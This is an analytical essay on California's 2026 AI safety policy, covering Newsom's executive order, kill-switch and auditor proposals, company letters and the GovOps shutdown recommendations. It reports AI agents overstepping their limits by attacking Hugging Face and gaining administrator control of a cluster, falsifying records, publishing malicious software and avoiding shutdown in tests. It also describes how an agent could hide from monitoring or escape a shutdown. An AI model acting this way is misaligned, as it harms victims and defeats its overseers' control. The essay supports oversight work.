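SB 53 requires large developers to write safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, but does not assign anyone to check them. Newsom asked about requiring independent verification under "standards determined to be adequate by an independent verification organization".

As worded, this makes the IVO the judge of the standards, but not necessarily the one who checks companies against them. An accounting firm, for example, might use a standard accepted by an IVO to compare a company's records with the company's own framework. But the order does not provide for a single standard, so if one IVO accepted a weaker standard than another, companies could look for the weaker one.

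"Verified" is also ambiguous. A verifier could check whether a company's statements are true, or whether its safeguards are good enough. Judging the safeguards would do more for safety but would give a private organisation a lot of influence over how safe a model has to be.

Timing could be the most contentious detail. A developer must publish its transparency report before or when it releases a model. If an IVO had to finish checking the report first, it could delay the release, which would give it something close to a veto. Customers might use a model for months relying on a report that was wrong if the check could come later. Newsom did not choose between these options or say what should happen to a company that fails the check.

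The order also refers to documents that companies "are required to file", which does not quite match SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the law, shows that companies publish their frameworks and transparency reports on their own websites. They send the state only incident reports and summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. A new law would need to specify whether the verifier sees those summaries or the full assessments. The verifier should see the full assessments, because an accurate summary can still omit the worst result.

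### The kill switch

Newsom's request on the kill switch is a single sentence about requiring one for frontier models, with an IVO verifying on an ongoing basis that it works. He put "kill switch" in quotation marks and did not define it.

The biggest omission is who could use the kill switch. It could be the company's chief executive, an engineer on call, the onsite auditor, a court or the governor, but the order mentions none of them. It also sets no conditions for using the switch. SB 1047 would have required developers to write those down in advance.

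Another open question is what counts as "off". A developer could stop answering customers' requests but keep using the model internally. That would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were running in OpenAI's own tests. The developer could also stop every running copy but keep the weights on a disk so that it could restart the model later. Or it could delete the weights, though few people would want that after a false alarm.

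Even a complete shutdown would not undo what an agent had already done. For example, turning off Claude Mythos 5 after it published its malicious software package would have left the package in place. A useful requirement would therefore include cleaning up, or at least warning the people affected.

The IVO's continual testing is difficult in practice because the most convincing test, turning the model off, interrupts everyone who uses it. A drill on a spare copy is less disruptive, but it doesn't show that the company can stop thousands of machines in several data centres at once. GovOps could have suggested frequent small drills and an occasional full one at a quiet hour, as some hospitals do with their backup generators.

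SB 813 allows a company to pay the IVO that assesses it, and the developer would presumably pay to build the switch. The order does not address who would bear the losses if somebody shut down a model by mistake and thousands of businesses stopped working. Those losses could be much larger than the cost of the switch, and fear of them could make people hesitate in a real emergency.

### More kinds of incident to report

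Newsom's fourth request was the most specific, and it's easy to see why he made it. SB 53 recognises only four kinds of critical safety incident:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

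The attack on Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone, and it caused far less than $1 billion in damage, the Act's threshold. The only other ground for reporting it was deception. The agents did falsify some of their records, but METR found no sign that they meant to fool people, and OpenAI could have disputed whether the episode showed a greater risk of catastrophe. So OpenAI probably had no clear duty to report the incident to California.

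Newsom wanted the definition to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. This sets a useful minimum, because any new definition must cover the Hugging Face attack. It gives little guidance on smaller events, such as the early warning that OpenAI staff noticed in late May. A definition broad enough to include that warning might also bring Cal OES thousands of reports of minor errors, such as an agent opening the wrong file.

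The request covers only the definition, so it would not change SB 53's deadline. A developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, however long ago it happened. Anthropic found its January incident in August, and a report that month could still have been on time. A company that never searches its old test records would have nothing to report. This is a serious weakness, and a longer list of incidents won't fix it unless companies also have to look for them.

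The AI Security Institute ran the British test using models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The order does not make clear who should report an incident that happens outside the developer's own laboratory.

### The clause on legal rights

The order's closing clause rules out enforceable rights of any kind, "substantive or procedural". Nobody could have sued over a missed deadline, and a company could not have challenged the recommendations on the grounds that GovOps consulted the wrong experts.

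The clause protects the state, its officers and "any other person". Someone harmed by an AI agent could not use this order to sue its developer for lacking a kill switch, though they might have a claim under other laws.

It does not affect the statutes. If GovOps misses the January 2028 deadline in SB 813, a court might order it to do the work, because the Legislature imposed that duty.

### How the publicity differed from the text

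Newsom also directed officials to give the order "widespread publicity and notice". His office publicized it in a press release on 18 September, which described the proposals as including "requiring independent third parties to write safety plans for frontier AI companies". But in the order, Newsom asks about outsiders checking the companies' plans, not writing them. The same release describes this correctly further down.

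The mistake matters because an outsider who wrote a company's safety plan could hardly give an independent opinion of it, and AB 1405 bars auditors from evaluating their own work. The company could also blame the outsider if the plan failed.

The release also announced that the order "convenes a group of world-leading experts" to provide a guide for the state. But the order creates no group. It makes GovOps responsible for the recommendations and requires it only to consult experts, without specifying how many, who they are or how they are chosen. *Newsom signs executive order to consider AI regulation* (Wright, 2026), a CNN report, repeated the governor's office's description of an expert committee that the order required to provide guidelines. CBS News similarly reported that the order formed a panel. Readers could easily have concluded that independent experts would write the advice, when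 officials who answer to Newsom would write it.

The release was also broader about onsite auditors, which it proposed for "frontier AI companies" and not just the large ones.

The headline phrase "advance the creation" makes it sound as if the state had started building a kill switch. Cirrone went further with "mandate". *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances 'Kill Switch'* (2026), from the local news site MyNewsLA, was more careful in writing that companies "could face" such a requirement, but it said they could face it "under" the order, when only a later law could impose it. These are small slips, and most of the articles explained further down that experts would consider the idea. But people who read only the headlines would have wrongly thought California had a kill switch law.

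### What Newsom took from the bill he vetoed

Kuang called the order a "change of tune" for Newsom because it revived parts of SB 1047. The comparison below takes the bill's wording from AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

| Newsom's request | Nearest rule in SB 1047 | Revived, changed or new |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors onsite at large frontier developers | An outside audit every year, with access to unredacted documents | Changed: the audits return, but the onsite presence is new |
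| Independent verification of safety documents | The yearly audit covered the developer's duties under its safety protocol | Changed: IVOs would judge the auditing standards, a job SB 1047 gave to GovOps |
| A kill switch | The ability to shut a model down fully, in place before training began | Revived, with continual outside testing added |
| Reports of loss-of-control incidents | Reports within 72 hours if a model acted without a user's request, or its controls failed, and this raised the risk of critical harm | Revived in part: the order proposes no new deadline |

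Newsom left out two of the bill's stronger measures, a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and a requirement that cloud companies be able to shut down customers' machines. The cloud requirement would have been a useful backup to a kill switch.

"Change of tune" is a fair description, although Newsom had vetoed the bill for other reasons. If he had signed it, the state could have spent the next two years learning how well the requirements worked, and might already have been able to answer some of what he asked GovOps in September 2026.

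### The idea of a special session

Newsom raised the idea of a special legislative session on AI in an interview that Politico published on 17 September, the day before he signed the order. Kuang reported that the GovOps recommendations could form the basis for one. The order does not mention a special session.

A California governor can call lawmakers into a special session, outside their normal calendar, to deal with subjects he names, though he can't make them pass anything. A special session was attractive because it could produce laws sooner. Lawmakers had finished voting on the year's bills at the end of August, and most laws from a regular session take effect on the following 1 January, so a bill passed in spring 2027 would normally have to wait until 2028. Under the state constitution, laws from a special session usually take effect on the 91st day after it ends, or immediately if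 two-thirds of each house pass them as urgent.

But Newsom had left himself little time. The recommendations were due on 16 November, three weeks before a new Legislature was sworn in on 7 December and less than two months before his term ended. Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026) reported on 26 November that he was "ready to go" but wanted legislative leaders to agree first. This was sensible, since a session that passed nothing would have been embarrassing and might have made the bills harder to pass later. A grassroots campaign, AI Special Session, urged him to call a session before leaving office.

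On 1 December, Newsom still described a special session as the ideal route. In *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, Wolffe (2026) judged that Becerra was by then more likely to be the one to call it, if he thought it necessary.

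## September and October 2026: the expert group and the first reactions

On 23 September 2026, five days after signing the order, Newsom named Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich to advise on the recommendations. GovOps had to write the recommendations and could ignore their advice, though Newsom's office described the four in a headline as experts who would "deliver on" the order.

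### The four advisers

Goldman was the first White House Chief Digital Officer and, according to the Governor of California, an early product leader at Google and Twitter. Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want) and on new ways to regulate AI.

Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study, was once acting director of the White House science office and led its work on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). The *Blueprint* recommended independent evaluation of automated systems and listed removal from use as a possible outcome of testing. This comes close to supporting a shutdown power, but the document was not binding and mostly addressed harms such as discrimination.

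Reich, a Stanford professor, studies how societies govern new technology. He had been a senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that made voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models.

All four issued statements on joining, and each mentioned independent oversight or verification. Only Goldman mentioned shutdown, listing "whether a model can be reliably shut down" among the hardest questions in AI safety governance. Newsom had chosen a group much better prepared to advise on auditors than on the kill switch promoted in the press release's headline.

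Newsom's office described none of the group's four members as a specialist in cybersecurity, biological weapons, emergency response or running large computer systems. A data centre specialist could have told GovOps how long it takes to stop a model running on thousands of machines, and what breaks when it stops. GovOps could fill some of these gaps, since the governor's office said the group would talk to leading technical researchers and Cal OES has expertise in emergencies. But a member could object to a bad idea as soon as it came up, without waiting to be consulted as an outside researcher would.

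The group also leaned further towards regulation than the one Newsom appointed after his 2024 veto. The earlier group included Fei-Fei Li, who had just called the kill switch devastating for open-source software. All four advisers in 2026 welcomed the order. None held a post at an AI developer, though Hadfield had previously been a policy adviser at OpenAI.

### Hadfield's regulatory markets

The idea of state-approved private AI verifiers comes largely from Hadfield's work on what she calls *regulatory markets*. She and Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, set it out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Clark later co-founded Anthropic, and the two returned to the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

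They start from a dilemma. Government officials usually know less about AI than the companies do, and they write rules slowly. Companies that regulate themselves know more, but they don't answer to voters. Hadfield and Clark's solution is to split the work between the government and private regulators:

1. The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
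2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods would achieve that result.
3. It requires every company in the industry to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but lets the company choose which one.
4. It checks the results and takes away the licence of a regulator whose clients fall short.

The private regulators then compete to find cheaper and better ways to meet the government's target. A regulator that invents a good automated test can sell it to many companies, so investors have a reason to pay for the research. An ordinary government agency rarely has the money or staff for such research.

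The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage bonds and they rated many far too highly. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by watching results and withdrawing licences. That could work for self-driving cars, because officials can count crashes. It is much harder for the risks that worry California, such as a model helping somebody make a biological weapon, because such a disaster may happen only once, and until then a lenient verifier could look as good as a strict one.

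California has adopted only part of this plan. SB 813 lets GovOps approve IVOs, which resembles licensing, but companies don't have to use them and the state sets no safety target. Newsom's request for auditors inside large AI companies would add the requirement but not the target, since his order suggests letting an IVO decide which standards are adequate. This is a serious omission because the public target holds the private regulators accountable in Hadfield and Clark's design. If the Legislature makes companies hire IVOs, it should also define what level of risk is too high, or at least have GovOps do so.

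### How the state gathered advice

The advisers had 54 days from their appointment to the 16 November deadline. Newsom's earlier working group had published a draft, taken comments and revised it. The 2026 order did not ask GovOps for a draft, so companies and campaigners had to respond to the order's four short requests and guess how GovOps would interpret them.

The state was also collecting the public's views on AI through Engaged California, an online programme for consulting residents. It began as a pilot after the Los Angeles fires, where it produced 19 recommendations on recovery. Newsom opened it to the whole state in May 2026, four months before the order, and released its findings on AI on 13 October. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), three ideas drew the most support:

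- holding AI companies accountable for the harm they cause;
- protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources;
- setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely.

One participant wanted to compel companies to "open up their black box", which is roughly what an auditor with full access would do. But the order covered neither who should pay for harm nor electricity and water, so the work GovOps was doing for November largely left out the public's first two priorities.

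GovOps helps run Engaged California, so GovOps staff could draw on the results, but Newsom presented them as a guide to AI policy in general. The results are also weak evidence of what Californians as a whole think, because anyone could join and people who already had strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to do so.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

Anthropic wrote to Newsom on 15 October and OpenAI on 20 October. Politico first reported the letters a week later.

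Anthropic went further than Newsom and wanted the state to be able to ask a court to block a model that posed a serious risk. As *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it, independent evaluators would report dangers to the attorney general. If he saw a near-term risk of catastrophic harm, he could ask a judge to stop the company from releasing the model, using it internally or developing it further.

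This was a big change of position for Anthropic. In 2024, one of its remaining worries about SB 1047 was that the attorney general could seek an injunction before any harm had happened. Now it was proposing almost the same power, provided that evaluators raised the alarm. In the meantime, its own models had broken into other organisations' systems, which may have changed some minds.

Anthropic may also have wanted protection from officials who act alone. In *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI models*, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters that in June the Trump administration had ordered the company to cut off foreign access to two of its models immediately, on national security grounds. The Commerce Department later lifted the order. That experience gives Anthropic good reason to prefer a judge, who must hear its side.

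A court is a sensible place to decide whether a company may release a model, but it is poorly suited to stopping an emergency. Even a judge who acts within a day needs somebody to bring the case. During the three-day attack on Hugging Face, nobody outside OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible, so in an emergency like that only the developer can act in time.

Anthropic accepted that the leading developers need a fast way to turn off their models. But it warned that a law requiring only kill switches could give officials a "false sense of reassurance", much as Newsom had warned of a false sense of security in his 2024 veto message. It preferred narrower measures, such as disabling one AI agent or cutting off one customer.

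Those measures suit some dangers better than others. Cutting off a customer is the right response when the customer asks for help with a weapon. It would not have helped in the Hugging Face incident, because the agents were running in OpenAI's own test, and disabling one agent would have left hundreds of others. OpenAI needed to stop the whole test but did not need to switch off ChatGPT for everybody, so Anthropic was right that the law should provide for something smaller than a full shutdown.

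Anthropic also suggested that auditors work inside the leading companies, which would pay into a state-run fund instead of paying the auditors directly. This would weaken auditors' incentive to please the companies, but not remove it if companies could still choose their auditor. Under Anthropic's proposal, large developers would also publish a risk report at least every six months. If those reports covered models that a company uses only internally, the public would learn about risks that SB 53 lets companies disclose to Cal OES in confidence.

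According to Stanciuc's summary of Politico's account, OpenAI also favoured auditors inside the companies and some way to shut models down, but it did not support letting courts block a model. This was also a change, since OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which contained similar rules.

By late October, the two companies whose agents had caused the alarm both accepted that a developer should be able to shut down its models, but they disagreed over whether anyone else should be able to force a shutdown. Anthropic's proposal is better on this point, because OpenAI's position would leave the decision with the company, and OpenAI made the wrong decision on 27 June.

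Their agreement on auditors is less surprising. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), a reprint of Kuang's article, reported that both companies had already said they would commit to outside monitoring. A rule that makes competitors do the same adds little to what they had already said they would do.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI had agreed with Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development, according to *Gavin Newsom's executive order increases AI oversight, proposes 'kill switch'* (2026), an article in the Daily Bruin, the student newspaper of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). That does not necessarily mean they supported the order.

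Many investors and founders of smaller companies wanted the government to do less. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself on Safety* (2026) reported that venture capitalists and AI founders at Tech Week in San Francisco were "ebullient" about the White House's hands-off approach. They were praising Trump's policy rather than responding to Newsom's order, but the two are hard to reconcile. The rules on large frontier developers would not cover most start-ups because they are too small, but start-ups might still fear that the state would later extend the rules to them or that the models they build on would become more expensive.

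### Would a kill switch work, and would anyone use it?

On the day Newsom named his advisers, Kay (2026) warned in *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations*, an article for the San Diego broadcaster KPBS, that a kill switch "might not be technically feasible". This is right for copies of a model that somebody has stolen or downloaded, but the October letters are fairly good evidence that a kill switch is feasible for models on a developer's own machines. Anthropic and OpenAI know their own systems, and either could have tried to avoid a shutdown law by telling Newsom that the engineering was impossible, but neither is reported to have done so.

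Valerie Sizemore, who co-leads Stop AI, a grassroots group trying to disrupt AI development, had a better objection. She told the Daily Bruin that people depend on AI too heavily to recognise when it has become dangerous, so nobody would think to use the switch when they should. She overstated this, since Hugging Face and the British institute both noticed attacks and cut the agents off. But OpenAI's staff behaved much as she describes, which is another reason to decide in advance which warning signs require a shutdown.

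Sizemore also thought the kill switch was aimed at a vague future takeover by AI and neglected the technology's specific threats. This criticism is less convincing, because Newsom's order cites attacks that had already happened.

Sizemore wanted California to ask a court for an injunction against developing new models without independent safeguards. She cited Florida, where Attorney General James Uthmeier had requested a temporary injunction against OpenAI on 28 September, alleging that the company had failed to assess and publicise ChatGPT's risks. Stop AI and Anthropic agree on very little, but both wanted judges to be able to stop a dangerous model. Sizemore's approach would not have to wait for a new law, but California's attorney general would have to persuade a judge that existing law already forbids what the companies are doing. SB 53, the state's main law on frontier AI, lets him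 sue for fines but does not mention injunctions.

A lawsuit would also have been quicker than a two-month study, but the study delayed legislation very little because lawmakers had already finished voting for the year.

### A matter for Washington?

Sanford Williams, a lecturer at UCLA's law school, thought an emergency shutoff was a promising step and might limit the damage from AI. But he told the Daily Bruin that the federal government "without a doubt" had to regulate something so important. He also asked Newsom to hear from the people affected, especially students.

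When Newsom signed the order, he also called for stricter federal regulation, Cirrone reported, but he argued that California could not wait for it. Events in Congress supported him. According to Rozen, members of the House had proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July, and in September a bipartisan group of senators was discussing a power to block unsafe models. Congress then left for its pre-election break without advancing the Senate proposal. A federal law would be better than a Californian one because it would reach every American developer, but that is no reason for California to do nothing in the meantime.

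Ajwang Rading, a lecturer in public policy at UCLA, was calmer about the timing. He said governments and companies still had a "window of opportunity" to slow down and think about what they were releasing. Kuang quoted a statement in which Newsom promised to act "before it's too late". Nobody knows how long the window is, but a short one would strengthen the case for the simplest measures, and wider incident reporting is simpler than putting auditors in every large company. The auditing profession was still small, and *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), a CalMatters article reprinted by News From The States, reported on 6 October that lawmakers were still learning what AI evaluators do and what can go wrong.

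### The Assembly hearing

On 27 October, the Assembly held an oversight hearing on how SB 53 was working. Members questioned AI executives and outside experts about cases in which companies had lost control of their agents, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026). The hearing was separate from the work Newsom had ordered but covered many of the same issues. It took place 20 days before the GovOps deadline.

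Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the auditor registry law, chaired it. She said it was not acceptable to put models "into the wild, and then accept the consequences", and she promised a comprehensive package of bills as soon as lawmakers returned. Lawmakers also asked the AI companies to help write the new rules. They need the companies' knowledge, but involving the companies could weaken the rules, as SB 53 lost its audits during the 2025 negotiations.

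At least one senator, Democrat Josh Becker, had already started. On 20 October he announced a bill on the "pacing" of AI development, which Wolffe described as the first of its kind. Lawmakers were now considering a bigger step than any of the four in Newsom's order, which had not asked GovOps whether the state should control how fast companies develop AI.

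## November 2026: the state's proposals for emergency shutdown

Newsom published the state's recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November 2026. The order required GovOps to send them to him by 16 November but set no date for publication. According to the Governor of California, GovOps wrote the report after consulting the four advisers and Cal OES. However, a CalMatters article reprinted by Lost Coast Outpost credited the report to the expert panel.

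GovOps proposed requiring companies to write "risk-containment protocols", procedures for containing a model and shutting it down if necessary, and to demonstrate that they can carry out a shutdown. It also proposed giving the state the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. In September, Newsom had asked about only the first proposal. Neither is binding unless the Legislature passes a law.

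### When the state could step in

Newsom's office and CalMatters described the trigger differently. The governor's summary says only that the state could act "in an emergency". According to Lost Coast Outpost, the power would apply when companies "refuse to take action" to contain a system that has gone wrong.

In July, OpenAI hadn't realised what its agents were doing, so it had not refused to stop them. If the law had let the state step in only after a refusal, the state would first have had to find out whose agents they were, tell OpenAI and wait for an answer. A phone call would probably have been enough in July, but a company might also agree to act and then fail, and a law about refusals would not cover that. A bill could deal with both problems by giving the company a short deadline to contain the model, after which the state could step in whatever the reason for the delay.

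"Emergency" also needs a definition. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI article for risk managers, points out that the word calls for a judgment rather than a measurement. It criticizes the phrase "serious and immediate danger" for the same reason. That phrase comes from the SAFE AI Act, a federal proposal that three House members outlined a day after Newsom published his report. The article advises companies to list observable warning signs in advance, such as a model acting outside its test environment or deceiving people.

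Those signs are good reasons to call a manager but would be poor triggers for a state shutdown. The governor's office counted "dozens" of recent incidents in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere, and few people would want a shutdown for each one. A law should probably also require that the incident is ongoing, that it could do serious harm and that the company has not contained it.

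*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal rules, offers a way to define "serious". Federal agencies would publish a scale of hazard levels for AI, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, and test it against real incidents. If such a scale existed, California could tie its shutdown power to the highest level.

The governor's summary gives the power to "the state" without naming an official, sets no time limit on a shutdown, and doesn't mention court review or a penalty for disobeying. GovOps evidently went further in the report itself. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, had expected the kill switch section to be "kind of silly", but found it useful on how shutdown powers should work. His comment appears in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), which collects only praise,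 though he did admit his initial doubts.

Each official who could give the order has a drawback. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack the same week the report came out, so an order from him might have looked like an attempt to pressure the company. The governor can act quickly but may have political reasons to confront an AI company or to avoid confronting one. Cal OES looks like the best choice because it already receives incident reports and is used to handling emergencies at any hour. But its director works for the governor, so choosing it would reduce the political problem without removing it.

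The law must also say what officials can order. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, read the report as letting the state "require corrective action" as well as issue emergency orders. That would be useful because officials who can only shut a model down will often do nothing. They would have less to fear from being wrong if they could instead order a company to stop a particular test or cut off a customer.

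### Six ways to stop an AI system

A model does nothing until a computer loads its weights and runs them. A company with millions of customers runs many copies of a model at once, on thousands of chips. To shut the model down, the company must stop all the copies and prevent anyone from starting new ones.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), sets out six steps for stopping an AI system that has escaped control, ordered from the most precise to the most drastic.

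| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | The developer or the business using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect the system and cancel its passwords | The developer or cloud company | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
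| Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, cannot be reached or has been compromised |
| Force others to cut the network connection | Internet carriers and the data centre's operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| Cut off the electricity | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the machines running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

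California's two proposals mainly concern the third step. The first would make sure the developer can shut down its model, and the second would let the state require a shutdown.

A state order helps with only some of the likely failures. Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why nobody may have stopped the system by the time people think of cutting the power: the developer is unwilling, the developer is unable, the system has turned the developer's own controls against it, or people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. An order deals with an unwilling developer and can settle a dispute over whether control has been lost, but it doesn't help a developer that has lost the ability to stop its model. The duty to demonstrate that ability therefore matters more than the power to give the order.

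Colgan and colleagues concluded that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut power to data centres. Data centres also have backup power, which kept them running in two recent cases when they lost their connection to the grid. In their paper, published three weeks before the California report, they criticised existing proposals for focusing too much on who should decide to stop a system and too little on how to stop it. GovOps partly addressed this by proposing that companies demonstrate that they can shut a system down, but the summary of its proposals does not cover data centres, networks or the grid.

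### A model on the developer's own machines

A model is easiest to stop when it runs only on machines its developer controls. Customers use it over the internet and never have a copy of the weights. The developer can refuse new requests, end running jobs and lock the weights so that staff can't restart the model without permission.

Anthropic had to do much of this in June, when the federal government ordered it to stop foreigners from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. It covered every foreign national, including those who worked for Anthropic or lived in the United States. Less than eleven hours later, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* that Anthropic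 had disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

This is the best evidence available that a shutdown of this kind works. It also shows that an order can affect more people than the government intended: the government wanted to exclude foreigners, but Anthropic decided that it could be sure of complying only if it cut off Americans too. A company that can quickly separate groups of customers can cut off only those an order covers, so California's containment protocols should cover partial shutdowns as well as full ones.

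The June episode was not a complete shutdown, because the order did not require Anthropic to stop American employees from using the models or to delete the weights. Officials would have to make clear that an order also covers tests, training and internal use, where the danger arose at OpenAI in July.

A shutdown of this kind leaves the weights on the company's disks, so investigators can study what went wrong. But somebody has to guard the weights, and the state needs to know if the company turns the model back on.

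Many developers also sell their models through cloud companies, which run the models in their own data centres. The developer may have a contract that lets it withdraw the model, but the cloud company's engineers would have to carry out the shutdown. A protocol that lists only the developer's own buildings would not cover these copies.

### Agents on other people's systems

An agent can act on a computer in one place while its model runs in another. The program that connects them sends the model a description of the situation, receives a decision such as a command to run, carries it out and sends back the result. If the developer stops the model, the agent gets no more decisions.

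By the time a developer shuts down a model, the model may have started a program that keeps running, copied private data or created an account with a password that no one else has. It could also have left behind a simple program that gets instructions from another company's model, in which case one developer's shutdown would only interrupt the attack.

In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could stop its models, but only Hugging Face could remove the agents from its servers, change the stolen passwords and check what the agents had left behind.

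So both the victim and the developer have to act, and the victim may act first, as Hugging Face did. The state could help by putting the two in touch. If Hugging Face could have called an office that knew which companies were running large hacking tests that week, OpenAI might have learned earlier that the agents were its own. Such a call would have been more useful than a shutdown order, since nobody outside OpenAI knew where to send one.

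In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals, OpenAI asks governments to require developers, services that host models, businesses that build on them, and users to secure the systems they control. This serves OpenAI's interests by spreading the burden to others, but it also fits the technical facts, because no single company's kill switch can clean up an attack that has reached dozens of servers belonging to other people.

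### Released or stolen weights

A shutdown works worst when somebody else has the weights, because the developer can stop only its own copies. A thief will also hide.

Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites that could run a model are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to see than those that could train one. A state official might know of every data centre in California that can train a frontier model and still not know where a stolen copy is running.

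A developer can also lose control of a copy without any theft. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a developer licenses a model to a mid-sized company, which fine-tunes it for hacking work and runs it as an agent in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and feeds the company false records so that the company's monitoring doesn't detect the break-ins. The developer has a contract with the company but no way to turn off the agent.

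In this case an order to the developer would achieve nothing. Officials would need to order the company that runs the agent to stop it, or the data centre to turn off the rented machines. Newsom's summary refers to companies shutting down "their models", so it is unclear whether a licensee counts. A bill should cover whoever is running the model, since they can stop it. SB 1047 partly did this by giving cloud companies their own shutdown duty.

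If the machines are in another country, California can do almost nothing itself. It could ask the federal government to approach that country, warn likely victims and help them defend themselves. Even this case assumes that the agent stays on the same machines. Colgan and colleagues warn that if an agent can set itself up on new machines faster than people can find it and issue an order, shutting down the machines is unlikely to work.

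The proposals are still worth keeping, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's most capable models run on machines that the companies or their partners control, and the alarming incidents of 2026 involved such models. But the weights need to be protected before anyone steals them. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they guard unreleased weights, and a state worried about shutdown should care about that security at least as much as about the kill switch.

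### How to test a shutdown

A convincing test has to show that the company knows where all copies of its model are, that it can stop them within a stated time, and that its staff will decide to do so.

An auditor could first check the inventory by comparing the company's list of running copies with records from the machines themselves, to find any copies the list leaves out. Electricity use would help because busy chips draw far more power than idle ones. It is also hard for an agent to fake from inside a computer, whereas METR found that OpenAI's agents had altered some of their own records.

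The auditor could then time each stage of a drill, from the alarm to the decision, and from the decision to the moment the last copy stops. Bureau of AI suggests that companies start with a discussion exercise, move on to a live drill where they can, and record how long the shutdown takes, who can carry it out and what breaks as a result. It also tells them to keep evidence of failed tests. This is good advice, and the state should support it by not punishing companies for honest failures in drills, because otherwise they will hold only drills they are sure to pass.

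Some of the drills should be unannounced, because the weak point may be the decision to stop, as it was at OpenAI on 27 June. An auditor could send the night shift a realistic alarm and see whether they look for reasons to carry on, which a test of the machinery would not show.

The switch also has to be out of the model's reach. The agents in July gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, and a shutdown command sent through that cluster might never arrive. In laboratory tests, models have sometimes acted to avoid being shut down, so a switch should not depend on the model's cooperation. The company could keep a separate control network, or staff who can physically disconnect the machines.

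A company can limit the disruption by running a live drill in one data centre at a time and moving customers to another. This would miss problems that appear only when everything stops at once, such as a shutdown tool that relies on the model it is meant to shut down. Such a dependency is plausible because AI companies use their own models to write and run software.

### The cost of a mistaken shutdown

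People who depend on a model lose it without warning when the state or the company shuts it down. A hospital might use one to summarise patients' records, a bank to spot fraud and a small software firm to write most of its code. The hospital's staff could read the records themselves, but more slowly, and the delay could harm a patient. The software firm might have to stop work and send its staff home.

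Switching to a competitor's model is the obvious fallback. It works better for a person who wants help with an essay than for a business whose software depends on how one model behaves. If a popular model went down, its competitors might not have enough spare chips to serve everyone who switched.

The June shutdown was a mild test of this. Stan (2026) reported in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that it came three days after the launch. Few businesses can have built much on the two models by then, and customers could go back to Anthropic's other models, which the order did not affect. Losing a model that businesses had relied on for a year would have been much more painful.

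Developers could reduce the harm from a shutdown by keeping an older model ready to take over, and the state could let them move customers to it. Hospitals and utilities could register in advance as users who need a warning or a few extra hours, provided that their copies are not the dangerous ones. Bureau of AI also tells businesses that use other companies' models to plan for an order that takes one away. They should do this whatever California decides, because models also go down for ordinary technical reasons.

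The length of the shutdown matters most, because officials can reasonably order a short pause on weak evidence but need much better evidence to keep a model off. Suppose that shutting down a model costs its customers $10 million an hour, and that officials fear an attack that would do $1 billion of damage, the amount in SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. A six-hour shutdown would cost $60 million, so it would be worth ordering if it had more than a 6% chance of preventing the attack. A 30-day shutdown would cost $7.2 billion, which is more than the damage from the attack. These numbers are invented and leave out deaths, which would justify much higher costs.

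Unless the law provides for compensation, the company and its customers will probably bear the loss from a false alarm. Compensation from the state would be fair to them but might make officials too cautious to order a shutdown. A fund paid for by large developers would avoid this problem, and charging them is reasonable because they create the risk and can afford the premiums.

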